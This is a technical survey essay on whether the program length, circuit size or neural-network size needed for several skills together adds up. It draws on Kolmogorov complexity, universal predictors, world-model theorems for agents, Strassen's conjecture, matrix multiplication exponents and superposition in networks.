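By the chain rule, turning a into c takes n bits, because a and c together take 5n bits and a alone takes 4n. Turning b into d also takes 5n − 4n = n bits. The longer single job therefore takes n bits in both sets, and the sum is 2n.

The first set is made of blocks. Take seven independent random blocks u, v, w, p, q, r and s of n bits each, and let

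a = uvws, b = pqrs, c = ups, d = vqs.

A program that turns a into c needs only p in addition to a, and one that turns b into d needs only v in addition to b. Since a contains v and b contains p, a single program can do both jobs by storing the XOR of p and v. The joint length is about n bits, and the additivity ratio is about 0.

The second set is geometric. It uses a three-dimensional space in which each coordinate takes one of 2^n values, with arithmetic that makes lines and planes behave much as usual. The space has about 2^(3n) points, 2^(4n) lines and 2^(3n) planes. Lines a and b are a random pair of intersecting lines, c is the point where they meet, and d is the plane that contains both. Finding c from a takes n bits, because the line has 2^n points. Finding d from b also takes n bits, because about 2^n planes pass through the line. Here the joint length is at least 1.5n.

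The proof bounds the number of pairs of lines for which one program can work. Any program for both jobs contains a rule that picks a point on each line and a rule that picks a plane through each line. It works for a pair of intersecting lines a and b only if the point it picks on a also lies on b, and the plane it picks through b also contains a. There are about 2^(7n) pairs of intersecting lines. If a program works for at most 2^t of them, then the program and a t-bit position in the list of those pairs together describe a and b. A random pair takes 7n bits to describe, so the program must have at least 7n − t bits.

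A first estimate of t is 6n, since there are 2^(4n) choices for b and the plane picked through b contains about 2^(2n) lines. This estimate leaves out the condition that the point picked on a must lie on b, and it would show only that the program has at least n bits.

To use that condition, Shen and colleagues look at one plane at a time. For each point c in the plane, let A(c) be the number of lines in the plane on which the program picks c. Let B(c) be the number of lines through c for which the program picks this plane. The number of pairs served in the plane is then the sum of A(c) × B(c) over its points. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the sum of A(c)² times the square root of the sum of B(c)². Up to constant factors, the two sums have these limits:

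- The sum of A(c)² counts pairs of lines in the plane with the same picked point. There are about 2^(4n) pairs of lines, and at most about one in 2^n has the same picked point, so the sum is at most 2^(3n).
- The sum of B(c)² counts the points that pairs of lines assigned to this plane have in common. Two different lines share at most one point, and a line shares 2^n points with itself. If the program assigns M lines to the plane, the sum is at most M² + 2^n × M.

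One plane therefore contributes at most about 2^(1.5n) × (M + 2^n) pairs. Over all 2^(3n) planes, the M terms add up to the number of lines, 2^(4n), and the 2^n terms also add up to 2^(4n). The total is about 2^(5.5n) pairs, so t is 5.5n and the program needs at least 7n − 5.5n = 1.5n bits. In the block version, by contrast, a single stored XOR works for 2^(6n) pairs.

The additivity ratio for the geometric set is therefore at least 0.5. Shen and colleagues do not know whether the joint length is 1.5n, 2n or something in between.

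They also give a less explicit construction with a larger difference. Each of the four strings now has n bits. Describing any two takes 2n bits, and describing any three, or all four, takes 3n. Each single job again takes n bits. In the easy version, a, b and c are random and d is the XOR of all three. The XOR of a and c turns a into c and b into d, so n bits are enough for both jobs.

In the hard version, d is the output of an irregular function Q of a, b and c, and the joint length is almost 2n. The reason is that there are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, and for typical a and c, only about one in 2^n of them turns a into c. That leaves about 2^(k−n) programs, which can turn b into at most that many different strings. If k is somewhat less than 2n, this is a small fraction of the 2^n possible values of d, so a d chosen at random is unlikely to be one of those strings.

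With a random function, though, d would depend on a huge table, and the joint complexity of the four strings would rise to 4n. Shen and colleagues avoid this by proving that some function defeats nearly all short programs at once and defining Q as the first such function that an exhaustive search finds. This description of Q takes only about log n bits, so a, b and c determine d with almost no extra information, as in the easy version.

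Two pairs of jobs can therefore agree in all fifteen complexities and still have additivity ratios of about 0 and about 1. If n is a million, each single job takes about a million bits, but doing both jobs takes about one million bits for the first pair and two million for the second. So no function of the fifteen numbers can give the number of bits needed to do both jobs. Vereshchagin and Muchnik prove a similar result for Shannon entropy, which measures the average information in random variables, so the effect isn't limited to program length.

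### From single inputs to policies

A policy meets the requirement "turn a into c" if it returns c when given a. A formula for the joint complexity of arbitrary requirements would have to cover this case too, so it would need more than the length of each requirement and the amount of information the inputs and outputs share.

The examples in which a program for two jobs need be no longer than a program for one are less relevant to policies. They work because a long input to one job contains what the program lacks for the other. A chess position, by contrast, takes under a thousand bits to write down and contains no information about French. A policy must also handle a great many inputs, so it can't rely on any one of them for the missing information.

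Suppose that each of two skills prescribes a random one-bit answer to every 20-bit input, and that one more input bit shows which skill to use. Each skill is then a random table of 1,048,576 bits, one for each input. Running the policy on every input recovers both tables, and here the list of inputs adds almost nothing because "all 20-bit strings" describes it completely. The policy must therefore be about as long as the shortest description of the two tables, or 2,097,152 bits, which is the sum of their lengths.

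The same reasoning applies to tables that aren't random. When each skill requires one exact answer to every input on a complete, easily described list, the joint length is the complexity of the pair of tables, and the chain rule gives the saving, as for any two fixed strings. A policy with unlimited inputs has no finite table, but applying the argument to its answers on, say, the first million inputs gives a lower bound on its length.

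But few real skills require one exact answer. Many chess positions have several good moves, most sentences have several acceptable translations, and it doesn't matter what the policy does with inputs that never occur. Each skill therefore allows many different tables, and the shortest joint policy can use whichever pair, one for each skill, shares the most. The jobs (a → c) and (b → d) are an extreme case, since each specifies the answer to one input and allows anything on the rest. Real skills lie somewhere between a job of that kind and a complete table, depending on how many different policies would count as good enough. The theorems on pairs of strings don't determine that number.

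## Learners and planners that cover many tasks at once

Sharing between two skills can save at most the length of the shorter program, but sharing among many skills can save far more because one general mechanism may serve all of them. Suppose that a separate program for each task takes 1,000 bits, while a planner, a program that works out how to reach a stated goal, takes 10,000 bits plus 50 bits to state each goal. For N tasks, the separate programs take 1,000N bits, and the planner with its list of goals takes 10,000 + 50N bits. The planner is shorter when there are 11 or more tasks.

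| Tasks | Separate programs | Planner and goals | Additivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 bits | 10,500 bits | 1 |
| 11 | 11,000 bits | 10,550 bits | 0.96 |
| 100 | 100,000 bits | 15,000 bits | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 60,000 bits | 0.06 |

The last column uses the shorter of the two options as the joint length, so for 100 tasks the ratio is (15,000 − 1,000) ÷ (100,000 − 1,000) = 0.14. As the number of tasks grows, the ratio falls towards 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05. It never reaches 0 because each task still adds the length of its goal, so the policy for 1,000 tasks is 60 times as long as the policy for one.

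The break-even number of tasks is the planner's length divided by the difference in length between a separate program and a goal. With goals of 900 bits it rises to 100 tasks, and with goals of 1,000 bits the planner never reduces the total length. The argument therefore depends on short goals, which are extremely rare for arbitrary tasks. With a given planner, 50-bit goals can pick out at most 2^50 of the 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits. For short goals to be enough, the tasks need a common source, such as a shared set of rules. For example, a table of moves for getting out of a maze needs an entry for every square, but a search program that receives a map has the same length for a hundred squares as for a million.

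### Predictors for every simple sequence

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied an extreme case where one program must learn every task up to a given complexity. The tasks are infinite sequences of bits, and the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A predictor is a program that reads the first k bits of a sequence and guesses the next one. It learns the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, with no limit on computing time or data.

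A predictor for a sequence never has to be much longer than the shortest program that generates the sequence, because it can run that program and copy the output. It can sometimes be much shorter. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complex the bits before that point are.

A predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to n, on the other hand, must itself be about n bits long. To prove this, Legg takes any predictor p and builds a sequence that p always gets wrong:

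1. Run p on the empty string, and make the first bit the opposite of its guess.
2. Run p on that bit, and make the second bit the opposite of the new guess.
3. Continue in the same way for ever.

A program can generate this sequence by running p and reversing each guess, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c, where c is the fixed number of bits needed for the instructions to reverse the guesses. Since p learns every sequence of complexity up to n but never learns this one, this sequence must have complexity greater than n. Therefore K(p) + c > n, so K(p) > n − c. Random guessing doesn't help p, because the sequence can always continue with whichever bit p is less likely to guess.

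About n bits are also enough. Of the programs with up to n bits, some number h print infinite sequences, and the predictor stores h. To guess bit k + 1, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then copies the next bit from a program whose first k bits match the sequence so far. If several match, it picks the first in a fixed order. Programs that eventually stop printing may mislead it early on, but for large enough k only the h programs that print forever remain, and the wrong ones eventually fail to match the sequence. Storing h takes roughly n + 2 log n bits, which is about 1,021 bits for n = 1,000, and the rest of the predictor is a fixed amount of code. The predictor uses h only to determine when it can stop waiting for programs that will never print another bit, and h doesn't describe any particular sequence.

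For n = 1,000, the predictor learns at least 2^900 sequences, because in any reasonable language, any 900 bits followed by zeros have complexity below 1,000. Separate predictors for each sequence would take at least 2^900 bits in total, even if each were only one bit long.

Legg also shows that one sequence can be about as hard to learn as the whole class. A predictor can simulate all predictors shorter than n bits and copy the guess of whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far. The sequence that always contradicts this predictor adds a mistake to the current leader at every step. Because there are finitely many short predictors, the mistakes of each one grow without limit, and none of them learns the sequence. Yet the sequence has complexity of only about n + 2 log n. A predictor for the whole class therefore needs to be only as long as one for the hardest sequence, up to a logarithmic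 term, so the additivity ratio is practically 0. Similarly, when one program converts two strings into each other, the harder direction sets the program's length.

Sequences this hard to learn are also extremely slow to compute. Suppose some program prints the kth bit of a sequence within 2^k steps, for all large k. A fixed predictor can then learn the sequence by running every program of up to k bits for 2^(k+1) steps and copying the first one that matches the bits seen so far. A program of constant length can therefore learn every sequence that anyone could compute in practice, though the program would take far too long to run. Limiting predictors' running time restores the lower bound in another form. Legg points out that the contradiction argument works for any measure of complexity under which reversing one bit adds little complexity, including measures that count running time.

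The lower bound implies that above some value of n, which Legg estimates to be on the order of 1,000, no consistent formal system can prove of any particular predictor that it learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs and print the first predictor proved to do this. That program would describe the predictor in far fewer than n bits, which contradicts the lower bound. Legg extends these conclusions to agents that learn to maximize reward, because they have to predict which actions bring rewards.

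### Stored and acquired skills

These predictors can be so short because they get most of the information they need while they run. A short program can learn any sequence that repeats a block, even a random block of a million bits. It gets about half of the first million bits wrong and almost none after that, but by then it has acquired the skill and its memory holds the whole block. A program that predicts the same sequence correctly from the first bit must store the block in advance, so it has to be about a million bits long.

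In terms of description length, for any learner, the data it receives and the skill it ends up with,

K(skill) ≤ K(learner) + K(data) + c.

If a short program can learn a skill from data, K(skill|data) is small, but K(skill) may still be large. If the data also have a short description, as AlphaZero's games against itself do, K(skill) must be small too. French text has no known short description, so this argument doesn't show that K(skill) is small for French.

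A predictor can't be right from the first bit on two different sequences without a label that shows which one is coming, because it would have to make two different guesses at the point where they diverge. A predictor that receives such labels and makes no mistakes has to contain both sequences, so the chain rule gives its length, and for two independent random sequences the lengths add. So the additivity ratio of 0 for Legg's whole class applies only to acquired skills.

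Goals can arrive at run time as well. If the planner in the opening example receives each goal as an input, it doesn't have to store the list of goals, and its length stays at 10,000 bits for any number of tasks. But a planner also needs information about the effects of its actions, which must be in the program unless the planner has time to learn it.

### A model of the environment inside the policy

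In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently capable policy does contain this information. Their environment has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent chooses one of at least two actions. For every state s, action a and state s′, there is a fixed probability P that taking a in s leads to s′. The agent sees the current state and chooses without randomness, and every state is reachable from every other.

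The agent receives a goal together with the history so far. A simple goal is to be in a certain state, or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of up to n simple goals to be completed in order, or a choice between several such sequences, where n is the goal's depth. Richens and colleagues assume that on every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. With δ = 0.2, an agent must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time on a goal that the best policy reaches half the time.

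Anyone who can query such an agent can estimate P from its choices. The trick is to offer a bet on how often one transition will occur. The agent has to visit state s and take action a, say, 100 times. It may aim either for at most r arrivals in s′ or for more than r. If P is 0.3, about 30 arrivals are likely, so a perfect agent aims for "more than r" when r is 10 and for "at most r" when r is 50. It switches when r is close to 30, and the switching point reveals P to within about 1 per cent. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only by a limited amount, since a clearly worse bet would break the assumption about its success rate. The estimate's error is at most

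√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and n = 251, this is 0.05. The error shrinks as goals get deeper, even for an agent that usually fails. For each transition, the proof uses only n of the vast number of goals the assumption covers.

In the compact version of the proof in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), the agent declares its bet by its first action, when it has seen only the starting state. A learner that starts without knowledge of the environment can't choose correctly, so the agent must have stored the information in advance.

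The result does not apply to agents that have no need to look ahead. Richens and colleagues show that if every goal has to be met immediately after the first action, even a perfect policy gives no bounds on the environment's transition probabilities, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work.

### From the world model to a bound on length

The procedure that recovers the probabilities is a fixed program, the same for every agent and environment that satisfies the assumptions. Attaching it to a policy gives a program that prints a model of the environment. Therefore

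length of the policy ≥ length of the shortest sufficiently accurate model − a constant.

The number of goals doesn't appear on the right-hand side. Suppose an environment has 200,000 states and five actions, which makes a million state-action pairs. A simple rule gives each pair two possible outcomes, and the probability of the first is chosen at random from the ten values 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. An agent with δ = 0.2 and n = 251 reveals every probability with an error below 0.05, which is enough to identify it exactly. Specifying one of ten values takes 3.32 bits, so the policy must be at least about 3.32 million bits long.

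A program that stores the million probabilities and computes the best action for whatever goal it receives is optimal for every goal. Without a time limit, the computation adds only a fixed amount of code, so the joint complexity of all these goals is about 3.32 million bits, whether there are a thousand or a trillion.

For a few goals, separate tables can be shorter than the model. A table that lists one of five actions for each of 200,000 states takes up to 464,000 bits. Seven full tables take 3.25 million bits and eight take 3.72 million, so the model is not shorter until there are at least eight goals. If the environment follows a short rule, the model is only as long as that rule. In chess, the consequences of a move follow from a few pages of rules, so the lower bound is weak.

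The break-even point can also be much higher. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) study an agent that maximizes a single reward function in an environment with N states and m actions, where all the transition probabilities are drawn at random. They prove that the optimal policy carries exactly N log m bits of information about the environment. There are m^N policies that assign one action to each state, and each is optimal in an equal share of environments, because swapping the effects of actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/m^N of the total.

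With 1,000 states and four actions, the optimal policy carries 2,000 bits. The environment has 4 × 1,000 × 999, or almost four million, independent probabilities. Storing each with ten bits takes about 40 million bits, as much as about 20,000 separate policies. In an environment without any regularity, a general model therefore takes more storage than separate policies until there are thousands of reward functions to serve. That threshold would be higher if policies for different rewards in the same environment share information. Harwood and colleagues' result concerns Shannon information averaged over random environments, and they leave a version for program length to future work.

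### How much competence the theorem needs

Few real agents come close to the best possible policy on every goal. Richens and colleagues tested a weaker condition, good average performance, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, their trained agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the goal depth the agents could handle. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover the probabilities accurately, at least in a small environment.

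Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that the original condition can't hold at all depths for an imperfect agent that chooses its action from the current state and the goal alone. For any failure rate δ below 1, the agent will exceed it on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls multiply over successive steps, so an agent that is 1 per cent less likely than the best policy to complete each step has less than 1 per cent of the best policy's chance of completing 500 steps in a row.

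This also limits the bound on length. If 1 − δ falls as 0.99^n, the error given by the formula is smallest at a depth of about 100, where it is 0.12 for P = 0.5. At that accuracy each probability accounts for about two bits instead of 3.3, and testing the agent on deeper goals doesn't raise that number.

Lu and colleagues propose assessing transitions one at a time. When the agent does well on a transition, they bound the error by a term proportional to 1/n plus a term proportional to δ. Their test needs the true probability as an input, so it can certify an agent's knowledge of a known environment but can't be used to explore an unknown one. The bound on length then covers only the transitions that pass the test, so an agent that is competent in one part of its environment needs a model of that part.

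The permitted error can also exceed the probability of a rare event. With δ = 0.2 and n = 251, a transition with a probability of 0.001 has a permitted error of 0.003, so the agent may behave as if that transition never happens.

Cifuentes relaxes several of the other assumptions. The theorem still holds for agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and for agents that see only part of the state. The agent also need only handle goals that offer a choice between two strings of steps, and the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n. The result for partly hidden environments is odd, as Cifuentes notes, because it covers agents to whom all states look alike. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, and all states look the same, a perfect agent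 needs no model. The information a policy has to store therefore depends on which features of the environment the goals make relevant.

### Containing a model and being short

The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) makes the distinction clear by defining a controller R as containing a model of a world W if K(W|R) < K(W), that is, if having R shortens the description of W. Under this definition, R need not include any part that imitates W.

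A lookup table that lists the right action for every state and every goal of depth up to n can satisfy this definition. Anyone could place the same bets with it and recover the same probabilities. But the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially in n, so the table would be extremely long. A policy that contains a model can be of any length above the lower bound. The planner shows that a short policy exists, but showing that a given capable policy resembles it would take a further argument.

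Solving the agent structure problem would require such an argument. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* defines it as whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them agents, usually one that involves some kind of search. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* credits the problem to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant and a later version by John Wentworth, who offered a bounty for progress.

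Alex Altair of Dovetail, a research group that studies the foundations of agency, has sketched a formal version. It runs each policy in a large class in many environments, then discards those that perform too far below the ideal or whose description exceeds a set length. The hope is that, as the run gets longer and the required performance rises, the policies that remain must increasingly consist of a model of the world, a planning procedure and a representation of what the agent values.

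The length limit is meant to exclude lookup tables. Performance alone can't exclude them, because a table can match any policy for a limited time. But a table needs an entry for every possible history, and an agent that observes one bit per step has about a billion possible histories after 30 steps. This is the opening calculation again, with table entries in place of separate programs. It shows that a planner fits under a limit that a full table exceeds, but other short policies might fit as well. Altair's version also doesn't define how agent-like a policy's structure is, so nobody can prove or refute it yet. Shortness can't serve as the definition, because a policy that always takes the same action is shorter than any planner. Claims that training for short descriptions produces goal-directed systems face the same difficulty.

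Dovetail's research fellowship produced a theorem about a simple class of policies. Each policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. The input encodes the goal, the environment's starting state and the history so far, and the automaton's final state determines the action. The environment grows in stages, each of which keeps the earlier states and goals and may add new ones. A policy's performance at each stage is the sum of its chances of success over all goals and starting states.

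In this setting, a lookup table is a finite list of inputs and actions, with one default action for everything else. Because the list covers only finitely many combinations of goal and starting state, the policy takes its default action on all the others. In the long run, its performance therefore can't grow faster than that of the constant policy that always takes that action. Any policy whose performance grows faster than that of every constant policy is therefore not a lookup table, and it must choose at least two different actions on infinitely many inputs each. An automaton has finitely many states, so it can do this only by returning to earlier states, and it must have loops on the way to both actions.

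This is a much weaker condition than being a planner. Even an automaton that always takes the same action has a loop, so the result adds only that loops lead to more than one action. A single loop can be enough to lead to two actions. For example, an automaton with two states that switches between them at every symbol takes one action after inputs of even length and another after inputs of odd length, and in a suitable environment it might beat every constant policy. The result excludes finite tables with a default action, but it puts no upper limit on the number of states, so an automaton that passes the test can still be far longer than a planner for the same goals.

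## The size of circuits and networks that compute several functions

A program that multiplies numbers in a hundred places can contain one multiplication routine and call it a hundred times. Each call adds only a few bits to the program's description length. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, each of which combines two bits into one and works once per input. It can't reuse a routine by calling it again, so a circuit that multiplies two pairs of numbers seems to need two multipliers. A single pass through a neural network has the same limitation, because each layer runs once. Size in this section therefore means the number of gates, arithmetic operations, neurons or parameters instead of bits of program.

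The direct-sum question is whether computing several functions on separate inputs takes as many gates in total as computing each one alone. Two 1,000-gate circuits placed side by side make a circuit of 2,000 gates. It is hard to see how a smaller circuit could compute both functions, since neither input contains information about the other, and for simple functions there often isn't one. Finding out whether 1,000 bits contain an odd number of 1s takes 999 gates, and doing this for ten separate inputs takes 9,990, because every bit has to enter a gate.

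### One hard function on many inputs

Functions that need very large circuits behave differently. Every function from n bits to one bit has a circuit with on the order of 2^n/n gates, a standard result stated in *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* (2024). Most functions need about that many, because a random function amounts to a table of 2^n random bits and the circuit has to encode all of them. For n = 20, the formula gives about 52,000 gates.

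Two copies of such a circuit would evaluate the function on two separate inputs. Dietmar Uhlig's 1974 mass-production theorem shows that, for large n, a circuit hardly bigger than one copy can do the same, even for 2^√n inputs.

*Quantum Mass Production Theorems* (2022) summarises the proof, which is simplest for two inputs x and y. Split the function f into two halves, f₀ for inputs that begin with 0 and f₁ for inputs that begin with 1. Each half has a table half as long as the table for f. Two copies of f would need four half-size circuits, but Uhlig needs only three:

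g₀ = f₀, g₁ = f₀ XOR f₁, g₂ = f₁.

Each half of f now has two recipes. One can get f₀ from g₀ alone or from g₁ XOR g₂, and f₁ from g₂ alone or from g₀ XOR g₁. The circuit picks the recipes so that x and y never need the same g:

| First bits of x and y | Answer for x | Answer for y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | g₀ | g₁ XOR g₂ |
| 0 and 1 | g₀ | g₂ |
| 1 and 1 | g₀ XOR g₁ | g₂ |

If x begins with 1 and y with 0, the circuit swaps them first. A few extra gates send the right input to each g.

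Splitting f by its first k bits gives 2^k pieces, and the same method needs 2^k + 1 small circuits instead of 2 × 2^k. For n = 100 and k = 6, it needs 65 circuits for functions of 94 bits. By the 2^n/n formula, their total size is about 8 per cent larger than that of one circuit for f, and this overhead shrinks towards zero as n grows. Repeating the construction handles more inputs.

The theorem compares the size of the joint circuit with the size needed for the hardest functions of n bits, so it gives no useful bound for easy functions like the odd-or-even test. It also applies only when the circuit computes the same function on every input. A circuit for a random function is mostly a stored table. Uhlig's construction reuses one table for many inputs, much as a program reuses a subroutine. But the tables of two different random functions have nothing in common, so a circuit that computes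 both needs about twice as many gates as a circuit for one.

### Strassen's additivity conjecture

Arithmetic circuits work on numbers, with additions and multiplications in place of logic gates. A common measure of their size counts only the multiplications of one input-dependent quantity by another. For example, the product of the polynomials a + bt and c + dt has coefficients ac, ad + bc and bd. Computed separately, these take one, two and one multiplications, or four in total. Three are enough to compute them together, because subtracting ac and bd from (a + b)(c + d) gives ad + bc. The additivity ratio is (3 − 2) ÷ (4 − 2) = 0.5.

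These three jobs share their inputs. In 1973 Volker Strassen asked whether the number of multiplications always adds when two problems of this kind have separate inputs. The coefficients of such a problem form a three-dimensional array, called a tensor, and the smallest number of multiplications that solves it is the tensor's rank. The ranks of separate blocks in an ordinary two-dimensional matrix add, by a basic result of linear algebra, and Strassen conjectured that the same is true in three dimensions. In 1986 JaJa and Takche proved this when either tensor has a dimension of at most two.

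The general conjecture is false. For any infinite number system, such as the rational or real numbers, Shitov (2017), in *A counterexample to Strassen's direct sum conjecture*, proves that there are two separate problems that take fewer multiplications together than the sum of their single costs. The construction has three steps:

1. Start with a large random problem, built so that about 0.34n² multiplications solve it. Two of its blocks, of size n × n × n, are problems on separate inputs. The other blocks are unwanted cross terms that mix the two.
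2. Show that the two wanted blocks need more than 0.34n² multiplications in total if one solves them separately, even with permission to add certain cross terms for free.
3. Pad each wanted block with many small tasks that cost one multiplication each. The results of these tasks can be combined to cancel the cross terms.

The padding adds work to both separate and joint solutions. A joint solution can then solve the large random problem with 0.34n² multiplications and cancel the cross terms without any extra multiplications, which separate solutions can't match.

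The theorem guarantees a saving of only one multiplication. Shitov's counterexamples are not explicit and are known to exist only for very large tensors, according to *Tensor rank of the direct sum of two copies* (Rupniewski, 2022). The paper proves that additivity holds for some small tensors. For example, multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes seven multiplications, and two such products with separate inputs take exactly 14.

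### One matrix and many vectors

Jobs that share part of their input can save far more. Multiplying an n-by-n matrix by one vector takes about n² operations, because each of the n² entries affects the result. Doing this separately for n vectors takes about n³. The n vectors can be the columns of a second matrix, so the joint job is to multiply two matrices. For n = 2, the separate products take four multiplications each, or eight in total, while a method that Strassen published in 1969 does the joint job in seven. The additivity ratio is (7 − 4) ÷ (8 − 4) = 0.75.

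Applying Strassen's method to blocks within blocks reduces the number of operations from n³ to about n^2.81. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that better methods had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, while many researchers expected the true value to be 2. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Computing n products together therefore takes about n^2.25 operations, which is more than the n² needed for one product but less than the n³ needed to compute all n separately.

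The methods that reach 9/4 build on fast multiplication of polynomials. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, explain that multiplying two polynomials with a and b coefficients takes a + b − 1 multiplications instead of ab. The method evaluates both polynomials at a + b − 1 points, multiplies the two values at each point and reconstructs the product from the results. For two polynomials with 100 coefficients each, this takes 199 multiplications instead of 10,000. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, also combines many polynomial multiplications into fewer and uses the savings in an explicit algorithm for multiplying matrices.

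By OpenAI's theorem, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions for every n, not counting additions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, five times the 100 million needed to multiply a matrix by one vector. As Maier describes the proof, a faster algorithm would make it possible to keep compressing a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem sets a minimum size per bit of input for these networks, even when one network tests many lists at once and shares work between them. The proof therefore depends on a partial answer to the direct-sum question for this test.

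How well the work can be shared depends on the number of vectors. Amanov and colleagues show that for n^k vectors the exponent is 2 if k is at most 1/2, and at most 1 + k + 1/(4k) if k is larger. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, reports that Virginia Vassilevska Williams has since shown such formulas to be exact. For n = 10,000, leaving out constant factors, they give these numbers of operations:

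| Vectors | Separately | Together | Together, relative to one vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^8 | 10^8 | 1 |
| 100 | 10^10 | 10^8 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10^12 | 10^9 | 10 |
| 100 million | 10^16 | 3.2 × 10^12 | 32,000 |

For up to √n vectors, computing all the products together has the same exponent as computing one. With n² vectors, the results alone contain 10^12 numbers, so no method could take less than about a third of the computation shown in the last row. The additivity ratio for 10,000 vectors is about 0.0009, although the joint job takes ten times as much computation as a single product.

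The constant factors matter too much at realistic sizes for the new exponent to change practical computing. The reduction in operations also depends on the vectors sharing one matrix. If each of the 10,000 vectors had its own matrix, the input would contain 10^12 matrix entries, all of which affect the results, and the operation counts would add up.

### Sharing neurons

Neural networks can also save neurons by letting features overlap, which is called superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this sentence is in French". Superposition lets a network store or compute more features than it has neurons. This works because the network's answers need only be approximately right and most of its features are inactive on any given input.

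*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that receives m features, each on or off, and has to determine for every pair whether both are on. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, but a single layer with far fewer neurons is enough if few features are on at once. Each neuron reads a random selection of the features and outputs the number that are on minus 1, or 0 if none are on. To check a given pair, the network averages the outputs of the neurons that read both features. The average is 1 if only these two features are on and 0 if only one feature is on.

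Other active features cause errors. Suppose each neuron reads 5 per cent of the features, and one feature of the pair is on along with one unrelated feature. About 5 per cent of the relevant neurons also read the unrelated feature, so the average is 0.05 instead of 0, which is still easy to distinguish from 1. With 20 unrelated features on, the average rises to about 1 and no longer shows whether both features of the pair are on. The saving in neurons is possible only because few features are active at once.

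Errors could also build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct them, so that a deep network d neurons wide can imitate a circuit about d^1.5 gates wide, provided few gates are active at a time. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network 10,000 neurons wide can imitate a circuit a million gates wide.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gave the first lower bounds on network size. For a broad class of problems, computing m output features takes at least on the order of m log m parameters and √(m log m) neurons, and the paper's constructions come within logarithmic factors of both bounds. So the number of parameters must grow slightly faster than the number of functions, while the number of neurons can grow roughly as the square root of that number.

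These limits come from a simple count. Suppose a network has to output a million features in a random new order. Specifying one of the possible orders takes about 18.5 million bits. If each parameter holds 8 bits, which is more than trained networks achieve, the network needs at least 2.3 million parameters, however the features overlap. Two layers of about 1,520 neurons each have that many connections between them. For four million features, the minimum is about 10.2 million parameters, or two layers of about 3,200 neurons each. Four times as many functions therefore need about 4.4 times as many parameters but only about twice as many neurons.

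According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Adler and Shavit showed that a network can store exponentially more features in its activations than it can compute. The same paper reports experiments in which small networks with few neurons but ample parameters were trained to check all pairs. The networks learned dense circuits and did not come close to the theoretical limits.

A policy's skills are more complicated than checks on pairs of features. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extend the idea to whole networks and ask how many small ones can fit inside a large one. They conclude that the limit depends on the total number of parameters in the small networks, not the number of neurons. Suppose each small network is 10 neurons wide and the large one is 10,000 wide. Only 1,000 small networks would fit side by side. But each layer has 10² connections in a small network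 and 10,000² in the large one, so a limit based on parameters would allow a million.

The first version of this calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, because the errors grew too fast from one layer to the next. The 2025 sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, changes the construction to fix this. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the corrected framework with hand-written weights on a simple task, rotating points in a plane. A commenter on that post says the framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, where T is the number of small networks, d their width and D the width of the large one. In the example above, this allows 4,000 small networks, four times as many as fit side by side but far fewer than a million. At this threshold, superposition fits more networks than placing them side by side only when the large network is more than 250 times as wide as each small one.

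This kind of sharing suits a policy that uses one skill at a time. A network that plays chess and translates French can use the same neurons for both skills, since no input requires both. It still needs enough parameters for everything the two skills don't have in common.

### Skills needed at two depths

A network may even have to store the same skill twice. Suppose a language model has to answer each of two questions in a single pass, in which information moves only forward through the layers. To answer "Who is the mother of the film's director?", the model must identify the director before it can look up the mother, so it needs facts about mothers in later layers. To answer "Where was the actor's mother born?", it must look up the mother before it can find her birthplace, so it needs those facts in earlier layers. If a person could appear in either question, the model may need to store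 the identity of that person's mother twice.

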